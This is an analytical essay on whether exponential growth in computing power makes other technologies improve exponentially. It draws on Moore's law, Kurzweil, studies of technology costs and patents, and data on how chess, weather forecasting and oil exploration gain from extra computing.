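# Does the application of computing grow exponentially? Computing power, other technologies and the idea of many small singularities

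## What it would mean for the application of computing to grow exponentially

Computing power is the number of calculations that a machine, or all the world's machines together, can do per second or per dollar. It has grown exponentially for decades, doubling at roughly equal intervals. The best-known description of this growth is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. Over the same decades, computers have spread into nearly every other kind of work. Engineers use them to design aircraft, biologists to read genomes and companies to keep accounts. The application of computing is this use of computers to improve another technology or field.

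Some forecasters argue that because computing power grows exponentially, and people design and run other technologies on computers, those technologies will improve exponentially too, and that at some point all of them together will change faster than anyone can follow. The physicist Baird (2013) describes this argument in *When will the technological singularity occur?* in order to reject it. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on what "exponentially" and "application" mean, and on which of several meanings a forecaster gives to "singularity", the usual name for the end point.

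### Kurzweil's law and the short reply to it

The most famous version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage produces methods that are used to create the next. His main example is computers. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper, he told the online magazine Edge, whereas by the early 2000s a designer set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil expects a new method to replace it each time, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last. They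 also cite a forerunner, the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output.

Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt is proportional to W, and W grows exponentially. He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so the growth rate of W itself keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questions why spending should follow a fixed path, since more knowledge ought to make the economy richer and so raise spending further. With that link added, W reaches infinity at a finite date, so the kind of growth the model produces depends on the assumption about spending.

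There is a larger gap. W is knowledge about computers and nothing else, so the equations, even if correct, cover only computers. Kurzweil nevertheless holds that the law "applies to all of technology", and for the rest he relies on examples, among them DNA sequencing, data storage and the number of machines on the internet. From these he concludes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade and that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (A plain doubling every decade would give roughly 14,800. He also expects the doubling time to shrink.)

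Exponential growth in computing power does not imply that technology as a whole improves at the same rate. Paul Waldman, writing in The American Prospect, borrowed a reductio from the novelist Nick Harkaway, which holds that if change doubled every year along with computing, 2023 would be 1,024 times as "changey" as 2013. This works against anyone who equates change with transistor counts, but not against Kurzweil, whose figures imply that 2023 should be only about twice as eventful as 2013. Baird gives a better example, that an architect with a computer twice as fast will not design a bridge twice as strong.

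Baird adds that computers cannot create anything new, so human ingenuity always sets the pace. This claim has not held up well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases in which AI systems designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices and helped to write the code of new AI systems. But the bridge example still holds, because a bridge's strength depends on steel and concrete no matter how good the designer is.

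### Four shapes of growth

Suppose that some quantity A stands at 1 today. Four simple rules for its yearly rate of change, dA/dt, give four very different futures.

| Year | Linear: 0.1 | Exponential: 0.1A | Hyperbolic: 0.1A² | S-curve: 0.1A(1 − A/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | no value | 6.95 |
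| 50 | 6 | 148 | no value | 60 |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time never changes. Here the doubling time is 6.9 years, whether A is going from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Exponential growth can also be slow: according to IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950, a doubling time of 35 years. Someone who asks whether other technologies grow exponentially may want to know whether they grow as fast as chips, but growing that fast is a much stronger claim.

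Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size, from 10% a year when A is 1 to 100% a year when A is 10. Starting from A = 1, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general test. If dA/dt is some function f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value upwards. This integral is 10 years for the hyperbolic case, where f(A) is 0.1A², but infinite for the exponential case, where f(A) is 0.1A. Some curves, such as Kurzweil's double exponential, grow faster than any exponential but still don't reach infinity in a finite time.

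The S-curve is hard for forecasters to distinguish from an exponential early on, because its ceiling, here 100, has little visible effect for a long time. After ten years the S-curve in the table is less than 2% below the exponential, a difference that few measurements of technical progress could detect, and growth does not begin to slow in absolute terms until year 46. Even if data fit an exponential well for many years, they are therefore weak evidence against a ceiling further up.

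Telling a hyperbola from an exponential is easier. On a logarithmic scale an exponential is a straight line, while anything faster bends upwards, as Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains. For a hyperbola, a plot of 1/A falls in a straight line towards zero. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses this plot for world population. A hyperbola fits the figures well from 1700 to 2000, and the extrapolated line reaches zero, meaning infinitely many people, in 2030, but the data depart from the line after 2000. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had made a similar extrapolation and named Friday, 13 November 2026 as doomsday. The exact day was a joke (it was his birthday), and Time reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population.

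### What people mean by a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is the point where a quantity becomes infinite, as the hyperbola does at year 10. Sandberg, who collected nine meanings of "technological singularity", found few if any defenders of literally infinite progress. He and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* both treat an infinity in a growth model as a sign that something outside the model will take over before that date. The model may still describe the years before then well.

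Another meaning concerns machine intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the event its popular name, the singularity, by which he meant the point at which intelligence greater than human drives progress. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge read that as a comment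 on ordinary technology. Without superhuman minds, he thought, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

Kurzweil's usage falls between these. He means a stretch of exponential growth so steep that it looks vertical to people living through it, and he grants that the growth rates stay finite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he dates it to 2045, when he expects people to have merged with their machines. Every stretch of an exponential curve is a magnified copy of the stretch before, so the date has to come from comparing the curve with something else. In his essay, Kurzweil compares computers with brains and forecasts that $1,000 will buy the calculating capacity of all human brains around 2049.

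Economists use "singularity" in a plainer sense. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) uses the word for a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* describes a jump in growth from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100%, which would cut the economy's doubling time from around 14 years to little more than one.

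People who argue about whether a singularity has begun often mean different things by the word. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), that a language model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so it cannot make itself smarter. That would rule out a singularity if the word meant a machine rewriting itself as it runs. Under Good's and Vinge's definitions, a model with fixed settings still counts if it surpasses human designers and designs a more capable successor.

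Sandberg notes that a singularity might also be local (the takeoff of one entity or small group) or global (a change in the whole economy). The idea of many small singularities is that technology accelerates in many separate bursts, each largely confined to one field, firm or region. One burst may help to start another.

A burst of this sort can happen without growth becoming infinite. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* observed that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular. Changing the rule for the hyperbola above to 0.1A²(1 − A/100) adds such a term. A then takes a little over nine years to grow from 1 to 10, but only about sixteen months to grow from 10 to 90, before it levels off just below 100. Those sixteen months would feel like a singularity to anyone working in that field.

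### What "application" might measure

The application of computing can refer to four quantities: the amount of computing a field uses, the results the field gets, the share of people and firms that use computers for that work, and the economic value of that use. These do not necessarily grow together.

The amount of computing in use is the measure most likely to grow in step with chip power, though some of that power goes unused. Baird invites readers to check how much of their own processor is in use and expects them to find a figure of about 5%. For someone who mostly writes documents, the extra capacity of a faster machine sits idle, but an engineer who runs large simulations will use all of it.

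Results can improve far more slowly than computing power grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord said that halving the remaining error of an AI model takes about a million times as much computing. A million is roughly twenty doublings, so a laboratory that doubled its computing every year and changed nothing else would need about twenty years to halve the error. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of investment. If investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings then arrive at a constant rate, while second-rate ones may grow as fast as investment. Whether a field's output grows exponentially can therefore depend on whether one counts all published papers or only great discoveries.

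The share of people who use computing cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. Kurzweil's figures for the internet show how quickly growth can reach such a limit. The number of connected machines doubled every year, from 20,000 to 80,000 over two years in the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million over two years about a decade later. At that pace, after another seven years there would have been more connected machines than there are people alive today. Machines can outnumber people, so the 100% limit applies to the share of people online and not to the number of machines.

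Economic value fits least well of the four. If the price of a calculation halves every two years and a firm doubles its use in that time, its computing grows exponentially while the amount it spends stays the same. The benefit per user may also level off. Waldman points out that a first smartphone changed its owner's life more than a replacement with twice the memory did. Kurzweil himself, in a discussion that Sandberg quotes, said that the internet's value to him grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value to all users can still rise at least as fast as their number, so the answer depends on whether one counts the benefit to each user or to everyone.

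Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but he holds that this has "no necessary implication" for the growth of the economy as a whole. Production also takes labour, energy and materials, and consumers need things that are not electronic, such as food. If cheap information can readily replace these, growth may speed up enormously. If it cannot, Nordhaus concludes, further improvement in computers will eventually be irrelevant to the economy.

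## How fast computing and other technologies have improved

Moore based his 1965 forecast on chips made since 1959. Their component counts lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and he extended the line from 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, which meant ten doublings in ten years. The industry kept to this forecast, and then for another four decades kept roughly to his revised forecast of a doubling every two years.

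The fastest computers of 2015 were about a trillion times as fast as those of 1965, so top speeds doubled about every 1.3 years. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a computation fell by 53% a year, which means it halved about once a year. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compared computers built between 1946 and 2009 and found that calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. Over such long periods, however, an exponential is only an approximation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite two studies in which the growth rate of computing itself rose over time, and suggest that Moore's law describes the record well only over spans of fifty years or less.

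The newest figures are for the chips that train and run AI systems. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these chips' performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%). At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing two Nvidia chips nine years apart gives the same average of 49% a year. The GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective.

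### Counting calculations, and paying for them

Measuring growth requires a unit that keeps the same meaning over time. Computing has a good one, the calculation, and engineers can count how many a machine performs per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses this to add up chips of different makes. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short numbers) per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100s.

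Counting only the number of chips would give a different curve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The H100 unit is also imperfect, because real programs rarely run at a chip's peak speed. The sales figures are uncertain too, mostly by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

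Total computing power grows faster than performance per dollar because buyers also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Dividing this by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in performance per dollar gives about 1.7, so spending must have grown by around 70% a year. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth therefore came from higher spending and the rest from better performance per dollar.

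Spending on computing is closer to its limit than chip improvement is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running by the end of the year. It also projects that yearly investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At 70% growth a year, investment would pass 10% of world output in about five years. If spending stopped growing, sales of computing power would still double every 1.7 years as long as chips kept improving at their recent pace.

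The total has not grown at a steady rate, even over the short period on record. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy chips, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The growth is still very fast, but its percentage rate has dropped so much that it is exponential only in the loose sense of the word.

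The largest projects have grown faster than the world total. The computing used to train leading language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI finds that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A few developers' computing can grow faster than the world total for a while if they take a larger share of the world's chips, but this must soon end. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies with 20% of the world's AI computing would hold about 80% within five years if they quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled.

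### How chipmakers kept doubling

Computing grew exponentially at three levels at once: the chip, the complete machine and the community of buyers. A lag at any level would have held back the other two.

A chip's main advantage is that it consists of huge numbers of identical parts. Shrinking each part to 71% of its former length and width halves its area, so twice as many fit in the same space. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and his team at IBM showed how to do this while keeping the heat from each square millimetre constant. Smaller parts also switch faster, and processors' clock speeds rose from about 5 million steps per second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. Few other technologies offer anything similar. For example, six doublings would take a car from 25 miles per gallon to 1,600, which no engineer knows how to achieve.

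Dennard's method stopped working in the early 2000s, when transistors had become so small that they leaked current and overheated. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 billion steps per second. Chipmakers switched to putting several processors on one chip, the kind of switch on which Kurzweil's forecasts rely, and calculations per chip continued to double. The speed of a single processor did not keep growing as it had, so a program that must carry out its steps one after another gained much less from the later doublings.

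A computer's speed depends on its workload as well as its chips. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out that if 10% of a program has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make it more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists got round much of this problem by changing the task. Searching billions of web pages, for example, can be split among all the available processors, and more processors can search more pages in the same time.

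The third level, the market of buyers, has to grow to pay for growth at the other two. Moore's second law, also called Rock's law, is that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Chipmakers could afford each new generation only because the market kept expanding. They also treated Moore's law as a target and planned their research to meet it, which is partly why it held.

Meeting the target took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the number of components on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. Each doubling was harder than the one before, so with a constant number of researchers the doublings would have come further and further apart. The exponential growth in components per chip therefore depended on exponential growth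 in research effort, and a field that cannot keep adding researchers is unlikely to get the same result.

### Wright's law and Moore's law across 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that exponential improvement is quite common. Bill Gates had called it rare in 2010, saying that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". The paper used yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It tested which of six proposed laws would have forecast the costs best.

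Under the general form of Moore's law that was tested, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of what anyone does. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost depends on experience and falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of the total number of units ever produced. Goddard's law relates cost only to the current year's output and so attributes progress to economies of scale. The other three laws combine these or add a one-year delay.

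For each past year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every law to the earlier data only and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's combination of the two fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that the team dropped it from the comparison. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly ahead.

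The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and total production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. For example, the cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year while production doubled roughly every three years, so cost fell by about 26% with each doubling of production. Either law fits this history. But if production suddenly began to double every year, Wright's law would predict that cost would fall much faster, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of decline as before.

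*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military goods in the Second World War, in which growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same is true of other technologies, part of their exponential improvement depends on exponential growth in production, and that part will weaken once everyone who wants the product has it.

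### How many technologies improve, and how steadily

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, largely from the same database. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount in 53 of them. The other 13 include petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 13% a year. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of three over 150 years with no long-term trend, while the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

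The figure of 53 in 66 probably overstates how common steady improvement is, because both studies used whatever records they could find. A technology appears in such records only if someone has measured it in a consistent unit for years. That is easy for electricity, which is measured in kilowatt-hours, but hard for television sets, which have improved so much that a set from 1960 and one from 2010 are hardly the same product. Singh and colleagues note that people have rarely if ever made such measurements for software and clinical medicine.

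Among the 53, costs do not follow a smooth exponential. Farmer and Lafond model each as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount in an average year, plus or minus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. From this they derive how far a forecast is likely to miss. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, relative to the variance of a single year's shock, is

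(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ reflects the shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and τ²/m reflects possible error in the estimated trend. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, a typical forecast error is about 4.5 times the size of a normal year's shock after five years, and 14 times after twenty. The approach worked well when tested on thousands of forecasts that could have been made in the past, up to twenty years ahead, once it allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, so their trends are harder to project.

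The rates differ widely. Four of the five fastest-improving technologies are computer hardware or closely related to it: hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. Their costs fell by between 36% and 58% a year. The fifth is gene sequencing. Polyester fibre is next at 12%, most of the other chemicals lie between 2% and 10%, and the cost of American milk fell by 2% a year. Information technologies follow the same kind of curve as other products but improve several times faster.

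### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

Cost records cover only a small part of technology. To estimate how fast the rest has improved, Singh and colleagues used 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The patent office sorted these by two separate classification systems. Where a class from one system overlapped substantially with a class from the other, the researchers treated the shared patents as one technology. This produced 1,757 technologies containing 97% of the patents.

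Singh and colleagues then used the position of each technology's patents in the citation network to estimate how fast the technology improves. A patent is central if many chains of citation between earlier and later inventions run through it. Earlier work had found a correlation of 0.8 between a related measure of centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate for 30 technologies whose rates had been measured. They fitted a formula to these 30 technologies and applied it to all the others. Centrality runs from 0 to 1, and if the average centrality of a technology's patents rises from 0.5 to 0.75, its predicted rate of improvement becomes almost five times as high.

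Technologies improve by an average of 19% a year on this estimate, but a few very fast ones raise the average. More than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year, taking at least five and a half years to double their performance. Of the 1,757 technologies, 201 (about 11%) improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for integrated chips. This fast group includes 106 of the 174 technologies in computers and communications (about 61%) and about 6% of all the others.

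The table below converts some of these rates, and some of Farmer and Lafond's, into doubling times. Both studies use continuous rates, for which the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. The highest rates differ greatly from ordinary yearly percentages. For example, a continuous rate of 228.8% means nearly tenfold improvement in a year.

| Technology | Evidence | Continuous rate per year | Time to double performance or halve cost |
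|---|---|---|---|
| Network management software | patents | 228.8% | 3.6 months |
| Engine-control software | patents | 175.9% | 4.7 months |
| Hard disks | costs | 58% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | costs | 50% | 1.4 years |
| Average of 1,757 technologies | patents | 19.2% | 3.6 years |
| Combustion engines | patents | 14.0% | 5.0 years |
| Solar modules | costs | 10% | 6.9 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | patents | 7.1% | 9.8 years |
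| Milk (US) | costs | 2% | 35 years |

The patent estimates deserve less trust than the cost records. The two agree in some cases, such as solid-state memory, where the formula predicts improvement of 41% a year and Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of memory chips fell at 45%. But for magnetic storage the formula predicts only 19.5%, against a measured 58% for hard disks, although the patent category is broader. The highest predicted rates are for software, where there are hardly any measurements to check them against. The method also assumes that every technology improves exponentially, so its results are not evidence that they do. Its inventors also have a commercial stake in it, since MIT News reports that they have applied for a patent and founded a company to develop it.

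Even so, the broad pattern of a few fast technologies and many slow ones matches the cost records. The amount of research in each field does not seem to explain this pattern, if patent counts are a fair guide to research. Network management software has about 65,000 patents and a predicted improvement rate of 229%, while the use of enzymes to make and detect biological molecules has about 59,000 patents and a predicted rate of 5.6%.

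### Whether Moore's law carries over to other fields

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected that forecasters of a singularity extend Moore's law indefinitely into the future and then assume that a second Moore's law will govern biology, nanotechnology or the study of the mind. One of his examples is the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from a drop of blood. Some people expected it to transform all of medical diagnosis at the pace of computing, though doctors already had more measurements than they knew how to use.

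Nordmann's other example is devices that connect the brain to a computer. In 2002 people could transmit 2 bits a minute through them, and by 2006 they could transmit 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. Two measurements cannot support such a forecast, because a straight line through them gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while an exponential gives 1.4 million bits. Nordmann himself objected that sending the bits takes intense concentration, which a faster device would not reduce.

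The cost records answer part of Nordmann's criticism. Solar modules have a long record of their own, so someone who expects them to keep getting cheaper doesn't need to rely on the trend in chips. Tests on past data show how large the error is likely to be, and it can be very large. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The evidence supports Nordmann on the second extrapolation, from chips to everything else. Almost nine in ten technologies improve more slowly than chips, most of them by a wide margin.

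A forecaster might reply that the slow fields have not taken up computing yet. If so, fields that use more computing should improve faster. This has some support. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes computers as a general purpose technology, one that affects many parts of the economy, partly because they have made the larger systems that contain them more productive. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies with central patents may improve quickly because they benefit from advances elsewhere. All twenty of their fastest-improving technologies involve software.

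But a field that uses software is different from one that consists of it. Software for controlling engines improves at a predicted 176% a year, while the engines improve at 14%. None of these studies recorded how much computing each field used, so we cannot use them to compare heavy and light users or isolate the effect of computing. A proper test would need data on both computing use and measured performance, ideally for the same field before and after it adopted computers. The existing cost records are poorly suited to this because many of the slowly improving technologies in them are chemicals, and the data for most of those chemicals come from a book published in 1972, when few chemical engineers had much computing power to apply.

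## What a field gains from each doubling of computing power

To find out what computing does for a field, a researcher needs records of the computing the field used and the results it got over the same years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles such records for five fields. Chess and Go are old tests of what computers can do. The other three are weather forecasting, predicting protein shapes and searching for oil, where better results are worth a lot of money.

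In each field they plotted results against the logarithm of computing power, so that every doubling covers the same distance, and fitted a straight line. For chess and Go, the result is a program's Elo rating, which scores players by whom they beat. For weather, it is the average error in US government forecasts of daily high and low temperatures. Protein predictions get a score from 0 to 100 for how closely they match the shape found by experiment. For oil, the result is the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells.

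| Field | Gain per doubling of computing | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation in results that computing accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 73 rating points | 242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 74 rating points | 246 | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.10°F less error | 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein shapes | 2.0 points out of 100 | 6.7 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore wells | 13 percentage points | 43 | 85% | 33 |

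Thompson and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that computing accounts for half or more of all improvement in these fields. This overstates computing's share, because software improved over the same decades, and fitting a line to results and computing alone attributes much of the effect of better software to computing. The researchers cite a test which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level only a few years later, with vastly more computing power.

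There is better evidence that extra computing does help. Before the US weather service asks for a faster machine, it can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the table. Thompson and colleagues also checked whether results jumped when computing jumped, and found a much weaker link. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase fell to 93 points, and changes in computing accounted for only 3% of the changes in rating. This test is harsh because programmers need time to make use of a new machine, but it leaves the exact shares of progress due to computing in doubt.

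The oil figures are even less reliable. The team planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because the data for the others were too sparse or too erratic. They also had to remove a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year, which they attributed to the easiest sites running out. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year. At the rate in the table, that would add roughly 10 points a year, so on these estimates the extra computing did not quite offset the downward trend.

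### Exponential computing, steady results

Let R be a field's results and C its computing power. The fitted lines have the form

R = a + b·log₂(C),

where b is the gain per doubling. If C doubles every two years from a starting value C₀, then C = C₀·2^(t/2) after t years, and

R = a + b·log₂(C₀) + b·t/2.

Results rise by b every two years, the same amount each time. Exponential growth goes in and linear growth comes out.

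The weather service's computing power, for example, doubled about every 1.7 years, or 27 times between 1972 and 2017. At 0.10°F per doubling, the error of a three-day temperature forecast should have fallen by 2.7°F, and it fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. Removing one more degree would take another ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computing power, and the degree after that would take a thousand times as much again. Falling computing prices have helped pay for these gains so far. If prices stopped falling, every further tenth of a degree would double the cost, which is why Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as Moore's law falters.

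This pattern arises in chess because each extra move of foresight multiplies the work. If each player has ten possible moves, a program must consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. If each extra move also adds about the same amount of playing strength, strength grows with the logarithm of computing power. Weather forecasting has a similar problem, because small errors in the starting measurements grow as the forecast runs. If the errors double every two days, halving the starting error extends the useful forecast by two days, and extending it another two days requires halving the error again.

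A power law fits the weather data almost as well as a straight line. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by the same percentage, here about 8%, so the error halves after 28 doublings, or 47 years at the weather service's pace. (Toby Ord's figure for AI models, about twenty doublings, is of the same order.) On this curve, results do improve exponentially, but only by about 1.5% a year. Between 1972 and 2017 the two curves never differ by more than a quarter of a degree, roughly the ordinary scatter in the data, so we cannot tell from the record which is right. They separate later, and the straight line reaches zero error in the 2060s, which no forecast of a chaotic atmosphere will do. The evidence that results improve slowly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve linearly.

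### Rating points, odds and games won

The shape of the curve also depends on how performance is measured. Elo ratings are logarithmic by design. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A chess program gains 73 points from a doubling of computing power, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5. The table below shows the results for a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and doubles its computing power every two years.

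| Year | Computing | Rating lead | Odds against the opponent | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 32 | 364 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 729 | 66 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1,093 | 539 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,457 | 4,390 to 1 | 99.98% |

For the same games, the rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, doubling every 3.3 years, and the share of points won follows the upper half of an S-curve that is close to its ceiling after twenty years.

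Which column matters depends on whether anyone benefits in proportion to what it measures. The mathematics alone cannot settle this, because any straight line becomes an exponential when used as an exponent, so a forecaster could easily pick whichever column supports the forecast. A person who just wants to win at chess gains little between year 20 and year 30, when the points lost in every thousand fall from about 15 to two. But someone who relies on a machine for millions of decisions, and is harmed by every mistake, would care about the odds, which are roughly the number of successes per failure.

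In the three economic fields, users mostly care about quantities that grow linearly or have a ceiling. An offshore well costs $650 million on average, according to an estimate cited by Thompson and colleagues, so each percentage point added to the success rate saves an oil company about as much as the one before. The rate also can't pass 100%. A farmer deciding whether to harvest before a frost will rarely notice that the forecast has become a third of a degree more accurate.

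Steady progress on one scale can feel abrupt to users who care mainly about a threshold. Chess programs improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, but for a grandmaster looking for advice, the big change came when the programs overtook the best humans. By 2021 the strongest program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had achieved, which implies odds of about 46 to 1 in its favor.

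### Weather forecasting before and after AI models

For most of its history, computer weather forecasting improved through larger simulations. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the leader in the field, shrank its boxes from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 in 2016. Forecasters would like to reach 1 kilometre and add more detail to the physics, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing. If computing power keeps doubling at the US weather service's historical pace, that would take another 18 years.

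Engineers build an AI weather model by training a neural network on decades of past weather until it can predict the state of the atmosphere six hours later. To forecast further ahead, they feed each prediction back into the network. Most of the computing goes into training. A finished model can produce a forecast in minutes, sometimes on a desktop computer, while the main physics models need hours on a supercomputer (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

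The largest break with the old relation is in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that makes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. At the pace of the previous twenty years, that gain would have taken about a decade. The model uses grid boxes 28 kilometres across, although forecasters had believed that predicting a storm's strength required a very fine grid. A smaller version with 111-kilometre boxes also does well, and Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why such coarse grids work.

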